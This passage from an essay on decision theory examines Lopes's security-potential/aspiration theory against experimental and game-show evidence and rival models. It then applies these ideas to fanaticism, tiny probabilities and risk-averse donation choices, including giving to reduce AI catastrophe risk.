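| 50% chance of $14, 50% chance of $8 | 50% | 50% | 0% |
| 10% chance of $20, 90% chance of $10 | 10% | 10% | 10% |

A low threshold favors the first lottery, a middle one the second, and a high one the third. Different students saw different thresholds. Over the eight menus with three lotteries, they chose as follows:

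| Type of lottery | Low threshold | Middle threshold | High threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rare bad result | 24% | 15% | 18% |
| Even chances | 32% | 49% | 29% |
| Rare good result | 43% | 36% | 53% |

Each type of lottery was most popular at the threshold where it gave the best chance of a donation. Averaged over the three thresholds, students chose the lottery with the best chance about 42% of the time, compared with the 33% expected if the threshold had made no difference to their choices.

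The same students also chose between ten pairs of lotteries twice, once with a reachable threshold and once with an unreachable one. They made the same choice both times in about 66% of cases, and 60% of their switches went in the predicted direction. Some students never switched toward the lottery that the donation favored, and others did so whenever they could. The average effect was therefore modest, perhaps because some students cared little about the donation.

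A theory that uses a fixed reference point and considers only the money a person wins cannot explain why the threshold mattered, but expected utility can if the donation counts as part of the outcome. Aristidou and colleagues take this approach in a model where utility jumps at the aspiration level. Their experiment supports the idea that people trade other features of a lottery for a better chance of success, but it does not show that people treat this chance as a separate criterion.

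### Targets that nobody set

Outside the laboratory, researchers rarely know what people are aiming for. Sokołowska and colleagues describe a 1956 study by McGlothlin of 9,248 horse races, in which losing bettors turned to long shots toward the end of the day. These bettors seem to have been trying to break even for the day, but their behavior also fits prospect theory, in which people take risks to escape a loss.

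Studies of companies are less consistent. Firms that meet their targets usually avoid risk, but those that fall short sometimes take more risk, sometimes less and sometimes the same amount. James March and Zur Shapira explained this by adding a second target, survival. A manager who has missed a profit goal may gamble to reach it, unless a loss could close the company. Lopes's theory also allows for this conflict between security and aspiration, but an explanation that can account for both more and less risk-taking needs an independent measure of how close a firm is to failure.

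*Deal or No Deal*, a British television game, provides better data because the choices are clear and the stakes are large. Each contestant owns one of 22 closed boxes, which contain prizes from 1p to £250,000. The contestant opens other boxes in rounds, and after each round a "banker" offers to buy the contestant's own box. The offers start at about 15% of the average remaining prize and rise to about 73% by the sixth round, when only two boxes remain.

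If those two boxes contain £10,000 and £100,000, a typical offer would be about £40,000. Someone determined to win at least £44,000 cannot do so by accepting the offer but has an even chance by playing on.

Andersen and colleagues analyzed 2,317 such decisions by 461 contestants, accounting for the chance that refusing an offer brings a better one later. Nobody asked the contestants for their targets, so the researchers estimated a curve showing how fully each prize satisfies a contestant's aspiration, from 0 to 1. The curve reaches one half near £44,000, which they acknowledge is optimistic, since contestants won £17,737 on average.

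In their mixture of two processes, the SP criterion received 35% of the weight (95% confidence interval 30% to 40%) and the A criterion 65%. They also found that utility flattened noticeably over these large prizes, as Lopes and Oden had suspected it might. Expected utility, added as a third process, accounted for only 6.3% of choices.

The last figure is less damaging to expected utility than it looks, because the A criterion, as Andersen and colleagues compute it, is itself an expected utility, with the aspiration curve as the utility function. The version of expected utility that accounted for 6.3% of choices used one family of utility curves that economists often assume. A defender of expected utility could reasonably claim much of the 65% as well.

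The estimated curve also rises gradually, with no step at £44,000. Contestants with sharp but different targets would produce such a curve when pooled, and so would contestants who valued each extra pound a little less than the one before. Because the researchers estimated the curve from the same choices it was supposed to explain, the data cannot show which description is right.

Other researchers assume a target, usually zero, so that any gain counts as success and any loss as failure. Diecidue, Levy and van de Ven (2015), in *No aspiration to win?*, tested this assumption in two experiments. If utility jumps at zero, turning a small loss into a small gain should make a lottery much more attractive than an equally small improvement elsewhere would. They found no support for a target at zero in either simple or complex lotteries. Their overall results were consistent with prospect theory,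 but could also come from people having different targets. Testing that second explanation would require finding out what each person's target is.

### Contests with other theories

In *The role of aspiration level in risky choice*, Lopes and Oden compared SP/A with cumulative prospect theory on the same choices. They used six lotteries with five outcomes each, which make 15 pairs. They added $50 to every prize to make a second set, multiplied the original prizes by 1.145 to make a third, and made a loss version of each set, for a total of 90 pairs.

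The added $50 raises the SP score of every gain lottery by exactly $50, so it cannot change how the lotteries rank on that criterion. But it can change their chances of reaching a target. If the target is $50 or less, every gain lottery in the second set is certain to reach it, so the A criterion no longer favors one over another.

SP/A, with six adjustable parameters, matched the majority's choice in 91% of the pairs. Cumulative prospect theory, with five, matched it in 87%, a difference of about four pairs out of 90. Lopes and Oden had fitted both theories to the same choices they used to compare them, which gives an advantage to the theory with more parameters.

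Brandstätter and colleagues removed this advantage by taking the numbers estimated from Lopes and Oden's lotteries and using them to predict choices in other experiments. They also entered a competitor of their own, the priority heuristic, which has nothing to adjust. For gains, people using it first compare the lowest prizes. If these differ by at least a tenth of the highest prize, they take the option with the better minimum. Otherwise they compare the chances of getting the minimum, and take the option with the lower chance if the difference is at least ten percentage points. If that does not settle the matter either, they compare the highest prizes. (Lotteries with more than two outcomes can require one more comparison, of the chances of the highest prize.)

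The rule reproduces the common-ratio effect without weighting probabilities. It picks a sure $3,000 over an 80% chance of $4,000 because the sure option's minimum is far higher. When the choice is between a 25% chance of $3,000 and a 20% chance of $4,000, both minimums are zero and the chances of getting nothing differ by only five percentage points, so the rule picks the gamble with the larger prize.

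The table gives the percentage of majority choices that each theory predicted. For cumulative prospect theory, the percentage is an average over several sets of estimates, none of them taken from the choices being predicted.

| Source of the choices | Number | SP/A | Cumulative prospect theory | Priority heuristic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kahneman and Tversky's simple gambles | 14 | 36% | 64% | 100% |
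| Lopes and Oden's lotteries | 90 | 91% (fitted) | 73% | 87% |
| Tversky and Kahneman's gambles against sure sums | 56 | 73% | 79% | 89% |
| Randomly generated gambles | 100 | 88% | 82% | 85% |

On the three collections where SP/A made genuine predictions, it predicted 79% of the choices correctly, compared with about 88% for the heuristic. SP/A did best on the random gambles, which were not designed to demonstrate a theory, and worst on Kahneman and Tversky's.

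The aspiration level in SP/A is supposed to depend on the situation, so a target suited to lotteries worth about $100 need not suit gambles for thousands. That is a fair objection to the test, but the theory also lacks a rule for setting the target in a new situation, and without one it cannot predict what people will choose there.

The heuristic also mispredicts some choices. Given a 74% chance of 88 points or an 86% chance of 19, it predicts that people will choose the 19 because the chance of getting nothing is lower, but most people chose the 88. In another set of 450 problems, the heuristic was 16 percentage points more accurate than SP/A when the two options had nearly equal expected values. SP/A was more accurate when one expected value was more than about twice the other, though in those cases predicting that people would choose the higher expected value was about as accurate as any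 of the more elaborate theories.

Brandstätter and colleagues also report a result of Michael Birnbaum's that is awkward for SP/A and the heuristic alike. Subjects chose between two urns, each containing 100 marbles:

| Description | First urn | Second urn | Chose the second urn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Split | 85 marbles pay $100, 10 pay $50, 5 pay $50 | 85 pay $100, 10 pay $100, 5 pay $7 | 63% |
| Combined | 85 pay $100, 15 pay $50 | 95 pay $100, 5 pay $7 | 20% |

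The two descriptions offer the same prizes with the same probabilities and differ only in that the first lists marbles of different colors separately even when they pay the same amount. SP/A uses only the total probability of each prize, so it must rank the urns the same way under both descriptions, whatever the weights or the target. Cumulative prospect theory must too. Birnbaum's transfer-of-attention-exchange model does predict the reversal, but it got only 69% of choices right in the larger contest.

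The evidence is stronger for the theory's aspiration part than for its SP formula. Changing a target changed some people's choices, both in a California laboratory and among Polish investors and bridge players. The evidence for the SP formula is mainly a close fit to the lotteries used to set its parameters and a good result on the random gambles. A jump in utility or a reference point at the target could also explain most of the target experiments. An experimenter could test Lopes's account more directly by adding or removing options, asking people for their target before each choice, and checking whether their preferences between the remaining options change with the target.

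## Tiny chances of enormous outcomes and priorities in AI

In the lotteries Lopes gave her subjects, every prize had at least a 1 in 100 chance. Moral philosophers debate whether a reasonable person can decline to gamble on far smaller chances of far larger outcomes, such as the survival of humanity.

### Fanaticism and its rivals

*In Defense of Fanaticism* (Wilkinson, 2022) describes a donor who can give $2,000 to either of two charities. One distributes bednets, and the donation would certainly prevent a death from malaria. The other studies how to compute with positronium, an exotic form of matter that might sustain infinitely many happy lives in the far future. The chance that the donation brings this about could be as low as 1 in 10^100. If happy lives add value without limit, a donor who maximizes expected value must fund the research.

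The general view behind this verdict is fanaticism, which holds that for any sure good and any probability above zero, some finite prize is large enough that a gamble with that probability of winning it is better than the sure good. *On Two Arguments for Fanaticism* (Russell, 2021) includes a matching claim about harm, that for every bad outcome, some tiny chance of an extreme disaster is even worse.

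One argument for fanaticism does not assume expected value. In *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, Beckstead and Thomas (2023) describe a dying person with a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to exchange it for a ticket that gives 10 years with probability 0.999, then for one that gives 100 years with probability 0.999², and so on. Each trade multiplies the years by ten and reduces the chance by only a tenth of a percent, so each seems too good to refuse. After 50,000 trades, the person has less than one chance in 10^21 of surviving the night.

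Beckstead and Thomas prove that every theory has an unwelcome implication somewhere along this sequence. A timid theory permits refusing a trade because of a tiny loss in probability, however much larger the new prize is. A reckless theory favors giving up any sure thing for an arbitrarily small chance of a large enough prize, which is nearly the same as fanaticism. An intransitive theory can rank each ticket above the one before without ranking the last above the first.

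Timidity conflicts with plausible judgments about which changes are improvements. Suppose that a 10% chance of saving 1,000 lives is no worse than a 9.9% chance of saving any number, however large. Suppose the first option is then changed so that it saves 10,000 lives in 99 out of every 100 cases where it succeeds, and 999 in the remaining case. This is surely an improvement. Making this kind of change a thousand times in all, each time saving ten times as many lives in the common case and one fewer in the rare case, produces a 9.9% chance of saving 10^1003 lives and no chance of saving anyone otherwise. If each change is an improvement, the original claim is false.

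Wilkinson's most elaborate argument concerns events that nobody can now affect. Suppose someone thinks a long shot is no better than a sure benefit, however large the prize. The total value of the world also depends on how life went in the ancient Indus Valley, and this person is uncertain about that. If the uncertainty is wide enough and the prize large enough, the long shot gives at least as good a chance as the sure benefit of reaching each possible total, and a better chance of reaching some. The long shot is then better by a principle that almost every theory of risk accepts. But the person also knows that they would again think it no better if they learned the facts about the Indus Valley, whatever those turned out to be. Wilkinson considers this more absurd than fanaticism.

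But fanatics face a similar problem. The St. Petersburg gamble offers a 1/2 chance of 2 units of value, a 1/4 chance of 4, a 1/8 chance of 8, and so on forever, so its expected value is infinite. Given two independent gambles of this kind, someone who maximizes expected value would exchange any result of the first, which must be finite, for the chance to play the second. They know this before playing either gamble, yet they cannot say the second is better. Beckstead and Thomas show that every reckless theory leads to a gamble like this, unless it violates an even more basic principle. Judgments that any further information would overturn are therefore a problem for both sides, so Wilkinson's argument is weaker than it first appears.

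### One chance in a million

Suppose someone can choose between 1 unit of value for certain and a one-in-a-million chance of V units, otherwise getting nothing. Utility is linear, so 2 units are worth twice as much as 1. The table applies Lopes and Oden's SP formula to this choice. The calculations are new and don't come from published work.

| Chooser | Weight on the one-in-a-million chance | Takes the gamble when V exceeds |
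|---|---|---|
| Expected-value maximizer | 0.000001 | 1 million |
| Security-minded (w = 1, qs = 1) | 10^−12 | 1 trillion |
| Security-minded (w = 1, qs = 2) | 10^−18 | 10^18 |
| Cautiously hopeful (w = 0.6, qs = qp = 2) | 0.0000012 | about 833,000 |
| Evenly balanced (w = 0.5, qs = qp = 2) | 0.0000015 | about 667,000 |

A security-minded person needs a far larger prize than an expected-value maximizer does to take the gamble. The typical person in Lopes's account accepts a smaller prize than the maximizer does, because even a little hope greatly increases the weight given to so small a chance. As long as h gives some weight to every probability above zero, a large enough prize V will persuade even the security-minded person.

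Beckstead and Thomas make the same point about the philosopher Lara Buchak's risk-weighted expected utility theory, which remains reckless unless utility has an upper limit. Her theory also applies a function to decumulative probabilities, and the SP criterion has the same form with linear utility.

The aspiration level makes more difference. The next table compares four ways of using a target, with probabilities left undistorted so that the SP score is expected value.

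| Rule | Target of 1 unit | Target of 2 units |
|---|---|---|
| Expected value × chance of success | Gamble if V exceeds 1 trillion | Gamble even if V is 2 |
| Expected value + 100 × chance of success | Gamble if V exceeds about 101 million | Gamble if V exceeds 999,900 |
| Chance of success alone | Never gamble | Gamble even if V is 2 |
| Reject options with less than an 80% chance of success, then maximize expected value | Never gamble | Neither option passes |

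When the sure unit meets the target, the product rule multiplies by the one-in-a-million chance twice, which raises the prize needed to match the sure unit to a trillion units. When the target is 2 units, the sure option has no chance of success and scores zero. The chooser then gives it up for a one-in-a-million chance of 2 units, which is worth two millionths of a unit on average. That might be reasonable for someone who will die without a second unit of medicine, but in most situations falling short of a target still leaves something worth having.

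The SP criterion alone, the product rule and the weighted sum are all reckless in Beckstead and Thomas's terms. The chance of success alone is timid, because every prize above the target counts the same. The screening rule is also timid. If the dying person wants at least one more year and insists on an 80% chance of getting it, they will accept 223 of the devil's trades and refuse the next, whatever it offers.

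A different screen makes preferences intransitive. Suppose the person rejects an option only if its chance of success is more than one percentage point below the alternative's. No single trade lowers the chance by that much, so they accept each one, but they would choose the original year over the final ticket. This resembles the cycles that Tversky observed in choices between ordinary gambles.

Lopes mentioned an old version of screening from Buffon, an early writer on probability, who proposed treating any chance below 1 in 10,000 as zero. She suggested that such a rule could make sense if chances that small have no noticeable effect on how people live.

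Buffon's rule fails when applied to each outcome separately. In a lottery with 20,000 tickets, each paying a different sum above $1,000, every prize has a chance of 1 in 20,000, so someone following the rule would ignore them all. Lopes's A criterion avoids this mistake because every ticket counts as a success when the target is $1,000.

Setting a minimum probability still leaves the problem of where to draw the line. With a minimum of 1 in 10,000, someone would refuse any prize, however large, at slightly worse odds, but would give up a sure unit for a 1 in 10,000 chance of 10,001 units. Beckstead and Thomas doubt that any threshold can exclude all the objectionable long shots without also excluding acceptable ones.

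The screen also works only if the target concerns what the chooser gains or adds. If the target concerns the total value of the world, then by Wilkinson's argument the gamble passes any screen that the sure unit passes, provided that uncertainty about everything else is wide enough and V is large enough.

Wilkinson also objects to fixed targets because doubling the value of every outcome should not change which option is better, but under the product rule it can. With a target of 2, the rule favors a one-in-a-million chance of 2 units over a sure 1. If both prizes are doubled, it favors the sure 2 units. Wilkinson accepts such reversals for money or apples, which are useful only up to a point, but not for moral value, where each additional life should count as much as the last. Lopes's theory therefore seems to work as a guide only when someone has a reason to care about reaching a particular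 amount, as a subsistence farmer does with the tenth sack of grain. A donor who could save ten lives rarely has a similar reason to care about the tenth in particular.

### Insurance against the worst outcome

Lopes's theory connects with debates about giving through Buchak's theory, which weights outcomes in the same way. Buchak compares three kinds of project that raise expected value equally: steady help in ordinary circumstances, insurance against a terrible outcome, and a "lottery ticket" that makes a wonderful outcome more likely. Suppose the future has a 10% chance of being terrible (−100), an 80% chance of being ordinary (0) and a 10% chance of being wonderful (100). The entries show how much each project improves the security-potential (SP) score.

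| Project | Expected value | Security-minded (qs = 1) | Cautiously hopeful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adds 1.25 units if the future is ordinary | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.91 |
| Cuts the chance of a terrible future to 9% | 1.00 | 1.81 | 1.49 |
| Raises the chance of a wonderful future to 11% | 1.00 | 0.21 | 0.98 |

Both choosers prefer the insurance. Work that makes an AI catastrophe less likely would appeal to them for the same reason, if the catastrophe is the worst possible outcome.

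Pettigrew (2022), in *Should longtermists recommend hastening extinction rather than delaying it?*, questions that condition. Longtermists believe that securing a long and good future for humanity should be among the most urgent priorities. Pettigrew points out that a long future could also be miserable, which would be worse than extinction. In his model, one unit of value is a year of extraordinarily happy human life:

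| Future | Value | Probability now |
|---|---|---|
| Long and happy | 10^19 | 1 in 100,000 |
| Long but mediocre, or happy but shorter | 10^11 | about 99% |
| Extinction within a century | 10^4 | 1 in 100 |
| Long and miserable | −10^19 | 1 in 10 million |

In Pettigrew's example, a donation lowers the chance of extinction by 1 in 100,000 and raises the chances of the other three outcomes in proportion. This adds about a billion units of expected value, because a long happy future is a hundred times more likely than a long miserable one. But Pettigrew argues that a risk-averse person may prefer to donate to a charity that brings humanity to a quiet end.

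The SP formula can produce this result. For the security-minded person with qs = 1, the donation lowers the score by about 18 million units, because the formula squares the chance of the best future, from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10 billion, and doubles the weight on the worst. For the cautiously hopeful person, the donation raises the score by about 1.2 billion. With qs and qp both at 2, the preference for extinction appears only when w is above about 0.99. Pettigrew's conclusion therefore holds only for someone who cares almost exclusively about security, and Lopes thought most people also have some hope.

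His model also separates two aims in AI safety. Preventing extinction makes every kind of long future more likely, including a miserable one. Preventing AI from locking people into a miserable future directly removes some of the worst outcomes, so a security-minded person has a clearer reason to support this second aim.

### The state of the world and the difference one donor makes

Security has so far meant protecting the world from its worst states, but a donor may instead fear that their money will achieve nothing. Rethink Priorities' *How can risk aversion affect your cause prioritization?*, a 2023 report by Laura Muresianu, models both attitudes. It compares global health charities, animal welfare campaigns and two hypothetical projects to reduce existential risk (the risk of human extinction or a similarly permanent loss). One project is conservative, while the other has a higher expected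 value but is less likely to have any effect and more likely to backfire.

If the benefits last 10,000 to 100,000 years, the existential-risk projects do 5 to 100 times as much good per dollar as the next-best options. This holds under both expected value and Buchak's formula applied to states of the world. If the benefits last only 100 to 1,000 years, the projects do about as much good per dollar as campaigns to free hens from cages. The assumed duration can therefore matter as much as the attitude to risk.

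The results change when donors apply the extra weight to the difference their own money makes. Even slight aversion makes the riskier project worse than doing nothing, and moderate aversion makes the conservative one worse than doing nothing too. Rethink Priorities describes caution using a choice between saving 10 people for certain and gambling on saving 1,000. Someone who maximizes expected lives saved takes the gamble when its chance of success is above 1%. Someone who requires at least 3% would not give to any of the existential-risk projects. Under Lopes and Oden's formula, the security-minded person with qs = 1 would require 10%, while the cautiously hopeful person would accept about 0.84%.

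The gap between the two attitudes is especially large for AI. Some researchers now think the probability of an AI catastrophe is high, but one donor can change it only slightly. Suppose the probability is 10%, a donation lowers it by one in a billion, and avoiding the catastrophe is worth V. The alternative is a sure benefit of 1 unit, whatever happens with AI.

| What the chooser evaluates | AI donation is better when V exceeds |
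|---|---|
| Expected value | 1 billion |
| State of the world, security-minded (qs = 1) | about 556 million |
| Difference made, security-minded (qs = 1) | 10^18 |

In the second row, the donation slightly lowers the probability of a bad state. That state already has a 10% chance, and the formula gives it more weight than its probability. In the third row, the donor sees a one-in-a-billion chance of having any effect, and the formula squares that chance. The donor's temperament and the facts about AI are the same in both rows.

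Even when a catastrophe is likely, a donation to prevent it may be a poor bet because it may hardly change the probability. The problem may still deserve serious attention when each person's effect on it is tiny. If a million donors could together reduce the risk by one percentage point, each would account for an average reduction of one in 100 million. All of them might decline to give because their own contribution would probably make no difference, even though each would welcome the combined result. A government that could achieve the whole reduction would be considering a change of a full percentage point, which is not a tiny probability.

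In *Tiny probabilities of vast utilities*, Kokotajlo (2018) observes that views which reject long-term projects because of their small chances of success tend to undermine the case for voting, wearing a seatbelt or building safer nuclear reactors as well. But he also warns against putting extinction prevention above everything else when the chance of success is one in a quadrillion. *Better difference-making views* argues that almost any project can backfire, so donors who give extra weight to the harm they might cause will often favor doing nothing.

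### From description to advice

SP/A theory describes how people choose, so evidence that many people use targets does not show that they should. Wilkinson cites research in which jurors were as likely to convict on fingerprint evidence with a false-positive rate of 1 in 100 as on evidence with a rate of 1 in a million. A theory could describe those jurors accurately and still be a poor guide to how courts should weigh evidence.

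To turn the theory into advice, one would first need an argument that rational people may give extra weight to bad or good outcomes. Buchak offers one for rank-weighting. Such an argument would not show that they may do so when other people bear the consequences. Snowden (2019), in *Should we give to more than one charity?*, argues that they may not, and that donors should maximize the expected welfare of those they help. Pettigrew takes the opposite position in the *Monist* version of the paper, arguing that morality requires a risk-averse rule. Buchak (2026) connects choosing a risk for someone else with distributing benefits and burdens among several people. On such a view, a reason to help the worse-off of two people might also be a reason to protect one person against the worse of two possible lives.

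Moral uncertainty creates another difficulty for someone who rejects fanaticism but admits that it could be right. Beckstead and Thomas show that if this person handles doubt about moral theories the way expected utility theory handles doubt about facts, even slight confidence in a reckless theory makes the person's preferences reckless. The person could avoid this by following only the moral theory they find most plausible, but would then ignore the others however much was at stake.

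The aspiration level needs its own justification. Suppose a donor's target is that humanity survives the century, and only the chance of reaching the target counts. Then a one-in-a-billion reduction in the risk of extinction is better than certainly saving a million lives, because saving them would not make humanity's survival any likelier. If the target is instead to save at least one life, a donation that will certainly do so is better than any gamble on humanity's future. Lopes's farmer can base the target on the need to avoid hunger, but a donor would need a moral argument for choosing one target over the other.
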